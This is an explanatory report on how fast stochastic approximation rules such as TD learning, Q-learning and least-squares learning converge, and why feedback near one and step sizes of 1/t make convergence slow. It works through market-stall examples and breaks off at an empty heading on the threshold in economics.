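# How fast stochastic approximation learns, and why slow convergence matters for model-free and model-based learners

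## What are these learning rules, and what does it mean for them to converge?

Stochastic approximation is a way of finding an unknown value from noisy evidence. The learner holds an estimate and, each time new evidence arrives, makes a small correction that moves the estimate part of the way towards it. Statisticians developed the method in the early 1950s. Engineers now use it in control systems that adapt as they run, computer scientists use it to build programs that learn from reward, and economists use it to describe how households and firms might learn to forecast prices.

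Mathematicians have proved that many such rules converge to the right answer if they run forever. How close the estimate gets in the time an agent has is a separate question. The answer determines how much experience a learning machine needs, and affects whether people in an economy could plausibly hold the accurate beliefs that economists assume in most macroeconomic models.

### From a running average to a general rule

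Someone who sees prices of 10, 14 and 9 can add them up and divide by three, which gives 11. The same person can instead keep only the latest average and correct it as each price arrives:

new average = old average + (1/t) × (new observation − old average),

where t counts the observations. Suppose the starting guess is 0. The first price closes the whole gap and the average becomes 10. The second closes half the gap between 10 and 14, giving 12, and the third closes a third of the gap between 12 and 9, giving 11. The answer is the same, and the person never had to store the old prices.

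Replacing 1/t with a general fraction, and the observation with a general target, gives the rule behind everything that follows:

new estimate = old estimate + α_t × (target − old estimate).

Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, uses this update rule to connect the learning rules of economics with those of computer science. The step size, or gain, α_t is the fraction of the gap between target and estimate that one update closes. A decreasing gain, such as 1/t, shrinks towards zero. A constant gain always gives recent observations more weight than old ones.

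### Learning values from rewards

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act from rewards. In each period the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities it does not know. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor, γ, is the weight on the next period's value, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 in every period is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This sum, 1/(1 − γ), is the effective horizon, roughly the number of periods ahead that matter.

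No single observation reveals a value, because the rewards that make it up stretch far into the future. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gets round this by putting an estimate in the target. After moving from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent updates

V(s) ← V(s) + α_t × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate of the next state's value. Using the learner's own current estimate in the target is called bootstrapping.

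A market stall has two kinds of day, slow days that bring in 1 and busy days that bring in 3. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is fixed at 0.5, and both estimates start at 0.

| Day | Takings | Next day | Target | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | Busy | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | V(slow) = 0.50 |
| Busy | 3 | Slow | 3 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 3.45 | V(busy) = 1.73 |
| Slow | 1 | Busy | 1 + 0.9 × 1.73 = 2.55 | V(slow) = 1.53 |

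If slow and busy days alternate, the true values satisfy V(slow) = 1 + 0.9 V(busy) and V(busy) = 3 + 0.9 V(slow), so V(slow) is about 19.5 and V(busy) is about 20.5. These are Bellman equations, which relate the value of a state to the values of its successors. The estimates are still far below the true values, partly because each target contains another estimate that is too low.

TD learning evaluates a fixed way of behaving. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities cannot choose between actions using state values alone, because it cannot work out where each action leads. Q-learning therefore keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. Its target is r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′.

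Suppose the stallholder now chooses each day between a low and a high price, with the same discount factor and step size and all four estimates starting at 0. On a slow day, the low price brings in 1 and a busy day follows. The target is 1, so Q(slow, low) rises to 0.5. On the busy day, the high price brings in 4 and a slow day follows. The higher of the two slow-day estimates is 0.5, so the target is 4 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 4.45 and Q(busy, high) rises to 2.23. On the third day, which is slow, the high price brings in 2 and another busy day follows. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 2.23, or about 4.0, so Q(slow, high) rises to 2.0. This last target uses the higher of the two busy-day estimates, whichever price the stallholder chooses the next day.

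An agent that always took the action that looked best might never discover that another was better, so practical versions of Q-learning add exploration. A common method is to pick, with some small probability, an action that looks worse.

TD learning and Q-learning are both model-free because they learn values directly from experience. A model-based learner first learns how the environment behaves and then plans with that knowledge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) explains that economists use "model" to mean a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept, while reinforcement-learning researchers use it to mean the transition probabilities and the reward function. This report uses the reinforcement-learning meaning.

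A model-based stallholder could record the takings from the three days in the table, note that busy followed slow and slow followed busy, and solve the two Bellman equations together to get values of 19.5 and 20.5. The accuracy of these values would depend on how representative the three days were, and one observed change from busy to slow is weak evidence that slow days always follow busy ones.

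### Learning by regression

Economists more often assume that people forecast with a regression and re-estimate it as each observation arrives. This is least-squares learning, and the procedure that carries it out one observation at a time is recursive least squares. With a single explanatory variable x, a variable y to forecast and a coefficient θ that links them, the procedure keeps a running average R of the squared values of x alongside the coefficient:

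R_t = R_{t−1} + (1/t) × (x_t² − R_{t−1})

θ_t = θ_{t−1} + (1/t) × (x_t / R_t) × (y_t − θ_{t−1} x_t).

Suppose the stallholder forecasts takings from the number of coaches in the car park. Takings are 3 on the first day, with one coach, 4 on the second, with two coaches, and 1 on the third, with one coach. The coefficient goes from 3 to 2.2 to 2.0, the same values that an ordinary regression through the origin would give at each date. Rearranging the second line puts it in the general form, with target y_t/x_t, the takings per coach that day, and step size x_t²/(tR_t). The three targets are 3, 2 and 1, and the step sizes are 1, 0.8 and 1/6. The day with two coaches gets a large step because it carries more information about the slope.

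If x is always 1, then R is always 1 and the procedure reduces to the running average. With several explanatory variables, R becomes a matrix, and QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, a lecture with code, writes out that case. The least-squares learner is model-based in a modest sense, because its regression is a small model of how the variable being forecast moves, which economists call the perceived law of motion.

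### When the forecast changes what it forecasts

The coaches arrive whatever the stallholder believes. Prices are different. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, considered a market for a good that nobody can store and that takes one period to produce. Producers must decide how much to make before they know the price. Measure everything as a deviation from its long-run level, and write d for the response of demand to the price, s for the response of supply to the expected price, and u for a supply shock such as the weather:

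demand = −d × price

supply = s × expected price + u.

Setting supply equal to demand gives price = −(s/d) × expected price − u/d. The price therefore depends on producers' forecast of it. If they expect a high price, they produce a lot, and the price comes out low.

Muth proposed that expectations are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". When the shocks are unpredictable, the only forecast consistent with this is a deviation of zero, meaning that producers expect the long-run price, which is also the price they get on average. He argued that if the theory forecast better than the firms did, an insider could make money by running a firm or selling forecasts until the firms' aggregate expectation matched the theory. He did not suppose that producers solve equations, or that their forecasts are perfect or all alike. The idea has since become the standard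 assumption of macroeconomics. A rational expectations equilibrium is a state of an economy in which people's forecasts use the true probabilities, which their own behaviour helps to create.

That definition describes a resting place and gives no route to it. DeCanio (1979), in *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience*, found the literature "strangely vague" about how agents could actually get there. Least-squares learning is one candidate. Let producers forecast next period's price with the average of past prices, and write the market as

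price = a + b × forecast + noise.

The feedback coefficient b is how much the average target moves when the estimate moves by one unit. In Muth's market, b is −s/d, which is negative. It is positive when a higher expected price raises today's price. *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic Models* (Marcet and Sargent, 1989) gives a stock-market example, in which today's price is the dividend plus a fraction of the price buyers expect next.

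QuantEcon uses a = 1 and b = 0.6. The equilibrium forecast is 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, because a forecast of 2.5 produces an average price of 2.5. If there is no noise and the forecast starts at 0, the first price is 1 and so is the new forecast. The second price is 1.6, which moves the forecast to 1.3, and the third price is 1.78, which moves it to 1.46.

A TD learner in a world with one state, a reward of 1 every period and a discount factor of 0.6 would produce the same three numbers, because its target is 1 + 0.6 × V. For a learner that bootstraps, the discount factor is the feedback coefficient. However, the state is worth 2.5 whatever the learner believes, while the average price is 2.5 only when producers expect 2.5. Until they do, they average prices as if the process generating them were fixed, even though their own learning is changing it. Marcet and Sargent call this a "continually falsified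 assumption". Because the rule relies on it, one cannot derive the rule by applying Bayes' theorem to a correct model of the market.

### Which step sizes work

The problem that Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, set themselves had no feedback from beliefs. An experimenter wants the level of some input, say the dose of a drug, at which the average response equals a chosen figure, but sees only noisy individual responses. To find the dose at which half of all subjects respond, the experimenter lowers the dose a little after each response and raises it a little after each failure. Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared error goes to zero from any starting dose, provided that responses are bounded, that the average response never falls as the dose rises, and that it is strictly rising at the solution. Their proof also needs the step sizes to satisfy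 two conditions, which textbooks now write as

Σ α_t = ∞ and Σ α_t² < ∞.

Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the steps can move the estimate any distance. By contrast, the step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum. With these step sizes, a fixed target and no noise, the first update leaves 3/4 of the starting error, the second leaves 8/9 of that, and so on. The product of all these factors is exactly 1/2, so half the starting error never goes away.

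The finite sum of squared step sizes makes the effect of the noise die out. With a constant step size of 0.1, the influence of the starting point fades, but noise in each new target moves the estimate as much as it did before. If that noise is independent with standard deviation 1, the estimate keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Step sizes of 1/t meet both conditions.

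For TD learning and Q-learning, the conditions apply to each state or state-action pair separately, so the agent must keep returning to all of them. *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms* (Ljung, 1976) later relaxed the condition on the squares, requiring only that some power of the step sizes have a finite sum. This allows step sizes that shrink more slowly, such as 1/√t, but requires stricter limits on how often the noise takes extreme values.

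### The path that the average follows

Ljung's larger contribution, published in a journal in 1977, was a method for predicting where a rule of this kind will go when the targets depend on the estimates. The method grew out of simulations of a self-learning classifier that sometimes converged and sometimes diverged for no clear reason, as Ljung (1986) recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic*.

In updates 1,001 to 1,100 of a rule with step size 1/t, each step is about a thousandth, and the steps add up to about 0.095. The estimate hardly moves over this block, so the average target hardly moves either, and the estimate shifts by roughly 0.095 times the gap between the two. The noise in the hundred targets largely cancels. If each target has a standard deviation of 1, their combined noise shifts the estimate by about 0.01. Later blocks have smaller steps, and the noise cancels more fully.

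So the estimate comes to follow a smooth path, the solution of an ordinary differential equation:

rate of change of the estimate = average target at that estimate − estimate.

In the market with a = 1 and b = 0.6, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.4 × forecast. It is positive when the forecast is below 2.5 and negative when it is above, so the path converges to 2.5 from either side. For TD learning, the right-hand side is zero where the estimates satisfy the Bellman equations. Ljung calls the time in this equation fictitious. It is the sum of the step sizes so far. With a step size of 1/t, this sum grows only like the logarithm of t, reaching about 5.2 after a hundred observations and 9.8 after ten thousand.

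Suppose the estimate keeps returning to a bounded region, and every path of the differential equation that starts there leads to the same resting point. Convergence theorems then guarantee, under technical conditions on the noise and the targets, that the estimate converges to that point with probability one. Ljung also proved a near-converse, that the estimate cannot settle at a point if nearby paths of the differential equation move away from it.

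Marcet and Sargent applied both results to economies. Least-squares learning can converge only to a rational expectations equilibrium, and in the linear market above, learners reach it if b is below 1 and have no chance of reaching it if b is above 1. Economists call the stability condition E-stability. The requirement that estimates keep returning to a bounded region can be hard to verify when people forecast from variables that their own beliefs affect. Marcet and Sargent often meet it by assuming that agents ignore any observation that would push their estimates outside a permitted range.

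### What the theorems leave out

Convergence with probability one means that in almost every run, for any margin of error, the estimate eventually stays within that margin. The theorems do not specify how long this takes. One rule might need fifty observations and another fifty billion, and both would satisfy the same theorem. Changing the first million observations would not alter the conclusion, though a household or firm may never see that many.

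Robbins and Monro wrote that the speed of convergence helps determine how useful a method is in practice, and they did not claim that theirs was efficient. Marcet and Sargent noted that the results then available did not let them derive the asymptotic distribution of their learners' estimates, which would describe how the remaining errors are spread after many observations. Moll, who wants learning to replace rational expectations in models of the whole economy, warns that the theorems for both least-squares and reinforcement learning hold only as t goes to infinity, and that learning may be slow in practice. He cites Sargent's later view that adaptive algorithms are doubtful as theories of how an economy moves in real time but useful for selecting among equilibria. The speed of convergence matters for describing real-time movement, but selecting an equilibrium requires only the limit.

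## Why can a rule that is certain to converge take so long to forget its starting point?

In the market with a = 1 and b = 0.6, the first three updates reduced the gap between the forecast and its equilibrium value from 2.5 to 1.5, then 1.2, then 1.04. Each removed a smaller share of the remaining gap: 40%, 20% and 13%. After a hundred updates, about 11% of the starting gap remains, and getting below 1% takes roughly 37,000. The example has no noise, so the delay comes from how the feedback coefficient and the step size combine.

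### The error after t updates

Suppose the estimate is wrong by some amount. Because the target moves by b for each unit the estimate moves, the target is wrong by b times that amount. The learner never observes its own error. It observes the gap between target and estimate, which is only 1 − b times as large, and with step size 1/t it closes a fraction 1/t of that gap. So

new error = old error × [1 − (1 − b)/t].

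With b = 0.9, an estimate that is 10 too low produces a target that is 9 too low, so the gap between them is only 1. The hundredth update moves the estimate by a hundredth of that gap, or 0.01, which is a thousandth of the true error.

Multiplying the factors for updates 1 to t gives the share of the starting error that remains:

b/1 × (1 + b)/2 × … × (t − 1 + b)/t = Γ(t + b) / [Γ(b) Γ(t + 1)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole: Γ(t + 1) is t factorial. For large t, the ratio Γ(t + b)/Γ(t + 1) is close to t^(b−1), so

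remaining share ≈ t^(−(1−b)) / Γ(b).

Convergence is slow because of the exponent, not the constant Γ(b), which is modest at the values of b where learning is slow (1.77 at b = 0.5 and 1.07 at b = 0.9). To halve the remaining error, the learner must multiply its number of observations by 2^(1/(1−b)), which is 4 when b is 0.5, 32 when b is 0.8 and 1,024 when b is 0.9. When b is 0.9, doubling the number of observations removes only about 7% of the remaining error.

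With step size 1/t, the estimate is a plain average of every target so far, so early targets count as much as the latest one. This does no harm when b is 0, because the targets don't depend on the estimates. But when b is close to 1, the early targets include much of the error in the learner's early estimates, and that error stays in the average.

The same arithmetic can arise without bootstrapping or self-fulfilling beliefs. In *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming*, Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) looked for the minimum of x²/10 by repeatedly stepping downhill from x = 1, with step size 1/t and no noise. The slope at x is x/5, so update t multiplies the error by 1 − 0.2/t, as it would for a learner with b = 0.8. After a billion updates the error is still about 0.0136 (the paper gives 0.015). With step size 5/t, the first update reaches the minimum.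 In both settings, the error shrinks slowly when the observed gap responds weakly to it and the steps are too small to compensate.

### A clock that runs on the logarithm of time

The differential equation from the previous section gives the same law with less algebra. The average target minus the estimate is −(1 − b) times the error, so along the smooth path the error shrinks exponentially fast, like e^(−(1−b)τ), where τ is the equation's time. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) proves a bound of this form for a version of Q-learning that takes risk into account. The largest error across all states and actions shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)τ).

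The error shrinks exponentially in τ, the sum of the step sizes so far. But with steps of 1/t, τ grows only like log t, so the error shrinks roughly as t^(−(1−b)). When b is 0.9, τ must reach about 46 before the error falls to 1% of its starting size, and after a billion updates it is only 21.3. With a constant step size of 0.1, τ would reach 46 in 460 updates, but with noisy targets the estimate would never settle.

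The sum of 1/t is infinite, so its running total eventually passes 46 and every other number. The rule is therefore certain to converge, but it can take too long to be useful.

### One state, one action

The simplest decision problem in which this happens has one state, one action and the same reward in every period. Ryzhov, Frazier and Powell (2018) studied it in *A New Optimal Stepsize For Approximate Dynamic Programming*. The estimate starts at 0, and the feedback coefficient is the discount factor, as for any learner that bootstraps. They studied this problem because the step size 1/t had become a kind of default in planning problems such as fleet management and energy storage, where each update may require solving a large optimisation problem and an algorithm may have time for only a few hundred updates.

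They bounded the learner's path between the solutions of two differential equations. Written as limits on the share of the starting error that remains after t updates, the bounds are

[(γ² + γ − 1)/γ] × t^(−(1−γ)) + (1 − γ)/(γt) ≤ remaining share ≤ (t + 1)^(−(1−γ)).

The right-hand side holds because the estimate rises steadily. Between updates, the true path climbs at a rate set by the last estimate. A smooth path that keeps adjusting its rate to its current, higher value climbs more slowly, so it stays below the true one. The left-hand side adds a correction term large enough to push the smooth path above the true one. The left-hand side is useful for large t only when γ exceeds about 0.618, because below that its leading coefficient is negative.

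Ryzhov and colleagues report that getting within 1% of the true value takes 10,000 updates when the discount factor is near 0.7, at least 10^8 when it is above 0.8, and at least 10^19 when it is above 0.9. These are rounded lower bounds, and the exact product gives larger numbers.

| Discount factor | Lower bound on updates | Exact product | Upper bound on updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 3,200 | 10,000 |
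| 0.7 | 60,000 | 1.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 0.8 | 500 million | 4.7 billion | 10 billion |
| 0.9 | 9 × 10^18 | 5 × 10^19 | 10^20 |

A computer doing a billion updates a second would need about 1,600 years for the last row. More than half of the starting error would remain after 300 updates. A discount factor of 0.9 is not extreme, since its effective horizon is only ten periods.

The upper bound is 100^(1/(1−γ)), so each extra period of effective horizon multiplies it by a hundred. In *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) showed that, for Q-learning in general, learning time with step size 1/t can grow exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), and they gave a simple example in which it does. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) credits Szepesvári with an earlier version of this result for the limit of many updates. The exponential growth results from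 the 1/t step size, and other choices avoid it.

Value iteration, the standard method of exact dynamic programming, replaces the old estimate with the target, which amounts to a step size of 1. In the one-state problem, each update then multiplies the error by γ, so when γ is 0.9, 44 updates bring the error below 1% of its starting value. More generally, Rawat notes that exact dynamic programming converges geometrically, while methods that learn from sampled experience have only slower, sublinear guarantees. The sampled learner takes small steps to average out noise. When there is no noise, those small steps slow learning without any benefit.

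### Closing two thirds of the gap

Coming within 1% may be more than a household or firm needs. A gentler standard asks how long the learner takes to close two thirds of the starting gap. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2026), in *Slow Learning*, use a rule of thumb that drops the constant Γ(b) and sets t^(−(1−b)) equal to one third:

updates needed ≈ 3^(1/(1−b)).

This is 3 updates when b is 0, 9 when b is 0.5, 243 when b is 0.8 and 59,049 when b is 0.9, so an increase in b adds far more updates when b is already high. If each update used one quarter's data, 243 updates would take about 60 years and 59,049 would take nearly 15,000.

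The rule of thumb gives the right order of magnitude, but the exact number of updates depends heavily on the first few steps. With b = 0.8 and steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the exact product reaches one third after about 114 updates. If the steps start at 1/2 instead, it takes about 346. Omitting the first step triples the wait because that step adds 1 to the sum of the step sizes, and later steps soon take hundreds of updates to add as much. Christiano and colleagues found a similar gap in their simulations. With b at about 0.84, the rule of thumb gave 881 periods, but the simulation took 2,343. Their steps began at 1/2 and then stayed somewhat below 1/3, 1/4 and so on.

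Starting at 1/2 has a natural meaning. A person who holds a prior belief as firmly as if it rested on λ earlier observations uses steps of 1/(λ + t), which is the form that Christiano and colleagues adopt. A first step of 1/2 means that the prior counts as one observation. When λ is large, the remaining share is close to

[λ/(λ + t)]^(1−b),

so the wait is roughly proportional to λ. With b = 0.8 and a prior worth ten observations, closing two thirds of the gap takes about 2,500 updates. The learner has to multiply its stock of evidence by 243, and the prior is part of the stock.

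For an ordinary average, where b is 0, the same prior would lose two thirds of its influence after only 20 new observations. A belief that would be easy to correct if it had no effect on the observations becomes very hard to correct when it leads them to partly confirm it.

### When beliefs push the other way

In Muth's market the feedback is negative. Suppose b is −0.5 and producers' forecast is 4 above the long-run price. The price is then 2 below its long-run level. The gap between forecast and price is 6, larger than the error of 4, so each update corrects more than it would if beliefs had no effect. The same formula shows that the error falls like t^(−1.5).

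If the starting forecast counts as one observation, getting the error down to 1% takes about 12,700 updates when b is 0.5, 99 when b is 0 and 14 when b is −0.5. (With a first step of 1 and no noise, the case b = 0 is trivial, because the first target is already the right answer.)

Strong negative feedback makes the early updates overshoot but doesn't prevent convergence. With b = −2.5 and steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first update flips the error's sign and makes it 2.5 times its starting size. The error is 1.9 times its starting size after the second update, 0.31 times after the third, and 0.04 times after the fourth. Producers who expected last period's price to continue would multiply their error by −2.5 every period and never converge. Averaging makes them converge because, once the steps are small enough, a large observed gap only speeds the correction. The law therefore holds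 for every b below 1, and only positive feedback makes learning slower than an ordinary average.

### Several estimates at once

A learner with several estimates can learn some things quickly and others slowly. In the earlier stall example, slow and busy days alternate, with takings of 1 and 3, and the discount factor is 0.9. The stallholder starts both estimates at 0 and, in each round t, updates both from their old values with step size 1/t.

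| Rounds | V(slow) | V(busy) | Average of the two | Busy minus slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 2.90 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 4.67 | 5.73 | 5.20 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 7.67 | 8.72 | 8.20 | 1.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.77 | 15.83 | 15.30 | 1.05 |
| True values | 19.47 | 20.53 | 20.00 | 1.05 |

The estimated difference between the two kinds of day is almost exactly right after ten rounds, but the estimated average is still a quarter too low after a million rounds.

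Each target contains 0.9 times the other estimate. If both estimates rise by 1, both targets rise by 0.9, so an error that the two estimates share has a feedback coefficient of 0.9. If the busy estimate rises by 1 and the slow one falls by 1, the busy target falls by 0.9 and the slow target rises by 0.9, so the coefficient is −0.9. The error in the average of the two estimates shrinks like t^(−0.1), and the error in their difference shrinks like t^(−1.9).

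The response of the targets to the estimates is a matrix, and these two patterns of error are its eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 0.9 and −0.9. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue shrinks most slowly, so it eventually makes up nearly all the remaining error. If the eigenvalues are complex, the errors also oscillate, and the real part determines how fast they shrink. So for a learner with several parameters, the feedback coefficient b is the largest real part among the eigenvalues.

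Christiano and colleagues prove that this b governs the speed of a broad class of noiseless learning rules, including nonlinear ones, once beliefs are close enough to the equilibrium. The error then shrinks at least as fast as t^(−(1−b)), ignoring factors such as log t that change more slowly than any power of t. A factor of log t can appear when the largest eigenvalue is repeated.

Some starting points give faster convergence, but a small change to them can remove the advantage. Suppose two estimates have separate feedback coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, so that the first converges more slowly. If the first starts exactly right, the overall error falls like t^(−0.8) forever. If it starts with an error a hundredth as large as the second's, the two errors are equal after about 220 updates, and the first then makes up a growing share of the total. Someone who watched only the first hundred updates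 would badly underestimate how long the remaining error takes to shrink.

*Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (Devraj and Meyn, 2020) analyses Q-learning near its solution, with the step size for each action in each state equal to one over the number of times the agent has tried it. Adding a constant to every estimate raises every target by γ times that constant, whatever the transition probabilities are. The matrix describing how targets respond to estimates therefore always has γ as an eigenvalue, and its other eigenvalues have smaller real parts, so an error shared equally by all the estimates is the slowest to shrink. Devraj and Meyn show that, for discount factors above one half, the expected squared error generally falls no faster than t^(−2(1−γ)) even with random transitions, which is the same rate as the squared error without noise.

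They also argue that the slowest error is often harmless. An agent choosing between actions needs to know which has the highest value, and an error common to all of them doesn't change their ranking. Subtracting a baseline from the estimates can therefore remove this error without changing the best policy. *Stability and Sensitivity Analysis of Relative Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sakha, Kamalapurkar and Meyn, 2026) extends this idea to learners that approximate values with a weighted sum of features. For these learners, ordinary TD learning can become arbitrarily slow as the discount factor approaches 1.

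The argument fails when a decision depends on the level of the values. For example, a stallholder offered 15 for the business would accept on a slow day even after a million rounds, although the stall is worth 19.47. Differences can also be slow to learn when states persist. If each kind of day were followed by another of the same kind nine times in ten, the feedback coefficient for the difference would be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 instead of −0.9, and the error in the difference would shrink only like t^(−0.28).

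## How does noise limit the speed, and why does one half matter?

Prices and rewards vary from period to period for reasons unrelated to any estimate, and every update passes some of this noise into the learner's estimate. The learner therefore has to reduce the noise as well as its starting error. Smaller steps average the noise out better, but they remove the starting error more slowly.

### Adding noise to the recursion

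Let the step size be g/t, where g is a constant, and let each target contain independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The gap between target and estimate still reflects only 1 − b of the learner's error, so

new error = (1 − c/t) × old error + (g/t) × noise, where c = g(1 − b).

The number c measures how strongly the updates correct the error. With the ordinary step size 1/t, it is simply 1 − b.

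The starting error shrinks like t^(−c), as it does without noise. The noise in target i enters the estimate multiplied by g/i, and later updates shrink it by a factor of about (i/t)^c. By update t it therefore adds about

g²σ² × i^(2c−2) / t^(2c)

to the variance of the error. Adding up these contributions gives three cases.

| Strength of correction | Sum of i^(2c−2) up to t | Error variance due to noise |
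|---|---|---|
| c > 1/2 | grows like t^(2c−1)/(2c − 1) | about g²σ² / [(2c − 1)t] |
| c = 1/2 | grows like log t | about g²σ² log t / t |
| c < 1/2 | approaches a finite limit | proportional to t^(−2c) |

When c is above one half, the typical error falls like 1/√t, as it does for an ordinary average of independent observations. When c is below one half, the typical error falls only like t^(−c), and the mean squared error falls like t^(−2c).

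The threshold is one half because averaging normally shrinks the error in proportion to 1/√t. Multiplying the error by √t cancels that shrinkage. At each update, the growth of √t raises this scaled error by about 1/(2t) of its size, while the correction lowers it by c/t of its size. If c exceeds one half, the correction is stronger and the spread of the scaled error stabilizes. Otherwise the spread grows without limit.

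On the slow side of the threshold, early noise has the most influence on the error. With b = 0.9 and step size 1/t, the noise in the first target eventually accounts for about 54% of the error variance due to noise, and the first ten targets account for about 90%. Christopeit and Massmann (2019), in *Strong consistency of the least squares estimator in regression models*, studied people who forecast a price that depends on their forecast. They proved that when c is below one half, t^c times the error converges to a random number, which differs from run to run. Two economies that differ only in their first few shocks will therefore approach the same equilibrium, but the ratio of their errors will settle at a constant that depends on those shocks.

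The starting point also keeps affecting forecasts when c is below one half. QuantEcon's *Adaptation in Artificial Economies* simulates economist Margaret Bray's market model with b = 0.7, a noise variance of 1 and an equilibrium price of 16.67. Forecasters start at 8 and average past prices, so c is 0.3. Under the recursion, forecasts after 1,000 prices are on average 0.84 below equilibrium, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Both numbers then shrink like t^(−0.3), so the shortfall remains about 3.6 times the standard deviation however long the market runs. If c were above one half, the shortfall would eventually become negligible relative to the standard deviation.

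### The best constant

For a given b, the value of g that minimises g²/(2g(1 − b) − 1) is 1/(1 − b). This makes c equal to 1, and the error variance becomes

σ² / [(1 − b)² t].

Even at the best setting, feedback multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − b)², which is 4 when b is 0.5 and 100 when b is 0.9. The observed gap contains only a fraction 1 − b of the error but all of the noise, so a learner that scales the gap up to recover the full error also scales up the noise.

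The table takes b = 0.9 and σ = 1. The last three columns show the standard deviation of the error due to noise.

| Observations | Starting error left, step 1/t | Noise, step 1/t | Noise, step 10/t | Noise, ordinary average with b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

With step size 10/t, the first update removes the whole starting error, because the observed gap is a tenth of the error and the step is ten times the gap. But the estimate is much noisier at first. After one update the noise has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 for step size 1/t, but after a hundred updates the two standard deviations are close.

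Choosing g too small is worse in the long run than choosing it too large. If g is twice its best value, the error variance is eventually a third above the minimum. If g is half its best value, c is exactly one half and the variance gains a factor of log t, so its ratio to the minimum grows without bound.

A value learner usually knows its discount factor and can set g accordingly. To do the same, forecasters in a market would need to know how strongly prices respond to their forecasts, and an ordinary average or regression fixes g at 1.

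### Several estimates at once

With several estimates, A is the response matrix, which describes how the targets respond to the estimates, minus the identity matrix. The condition is that every eigenvalue of gA has a real part below −1/2. Since b is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the response matrix, this again means that g(1 − b) must exceed one half.

When the condition holds, t times the covariance matrix of the errors approaches a finite limit Σ, the asymptotic covariance. It solves a Lyapunov equation, a linear equation for an unknown covariance matrix:

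(gA + ½I)Σ + Σ(gA + ½I)ᵀ + g²N = 0.

Here N is the covariance matrix of the noise, I is the identity matrix and ᵀ marks a transpose. gA comes from the corrections, ½I comes from multiplying the error by √t, and g²N comes from the new noise at each step. In the limit, these three effects balance. For a single estimate, the equation reduces to (1 − 2c)Σ + g²σ² = 0, which gives the formula in the first table.

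By a central limit theorem, the error multiplied by √t approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, even if the noise isn't normal.

The market stall with alternating days and a discount factor of 0.9 shows why a single g can work badly for several estimates. Suppose the takings now have independent noise with variance 1. A has eigenvalue −0.1 for an error that the two values share and −1.9 for an error in their difference.

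With step size 1/t, the difference between the two values has an asymptotic variance of 0.71, but their average has no finite asymptotic variance. With step size 10/t, the variance for the average is 50, the lowest possible, but the variance for the difference rises to 5.4. The larger steps also overshoot at the start. Without noise, round t multiplies the error in the difference by 1 − 19/t, so the error grows to 48,620 times its starting size after nine rounds, then shrinks and vanishes in round 19. A matrix of step sizes, with a different gain in each direction, can avoid this conflict between the average and the difference.

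### From a variance to a number of observations

An asymptotic variance translates directly into a sample size. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so being within ε of the truth with 95% probability takes about

n = 1.96² × asymptotic variance / ε²

observations. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, an ordinary average needs about 384. When b is 0.9 and the learner uses the best g, the asymptotic variance is 100 and the number rises to about 38,400. Chebyshev's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, gives a safer figure of 200,000.

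With step size 1/t, the asymptotic variance is not finite, so the formula cannot be used. If the noise is normal, even a learner that starts at the right answer needs about 260 trillion observations, as calculated from the exact recursion.

Devraj and Meyn go through three standard ways of deriving sample sizes, based on the central limit theorem, the mean squared error and the probability of rare large errors. Because the asymptotic variance is central to all three, they defend designing algorithms around it, although it strictly describes only behavior in the limit.

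### When the noise is correlated

Successive observations are often related. A bad harvest can affect prices for several seasons, and an agent's next state depends on its current one. Even in a Markov chain, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state, observations many periods apart can be correlated.

When noise persists from one period to the next, the variance of a single observation understates it. *Fastest Convergence for Q-Learning* (Devraj and Meyn, 2017) therefore defines N as the sum of the noise's covariances at all lags, positive, negative and zero. If each period's noise carries over half of the previous period's, this sum is three times the variance of a single observation. If it carries over nine tenths, the multiple is 19, and the 38,400 observations above become about 730,000. If the noise tends to reverse itself, the variance of a single observation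 overstates it.

Correlation does not change the one-half threshold, because the eigenvalues of A depend only on how the average target responds to the estimates. When a Q-learner keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state, the noise in its targets is uncorrelated at the solution even though the states are correlated, because the noise averages zero given the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. Learners that approximate values with a few features generally have correlated noise even at the solution.

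### The threshold in economics

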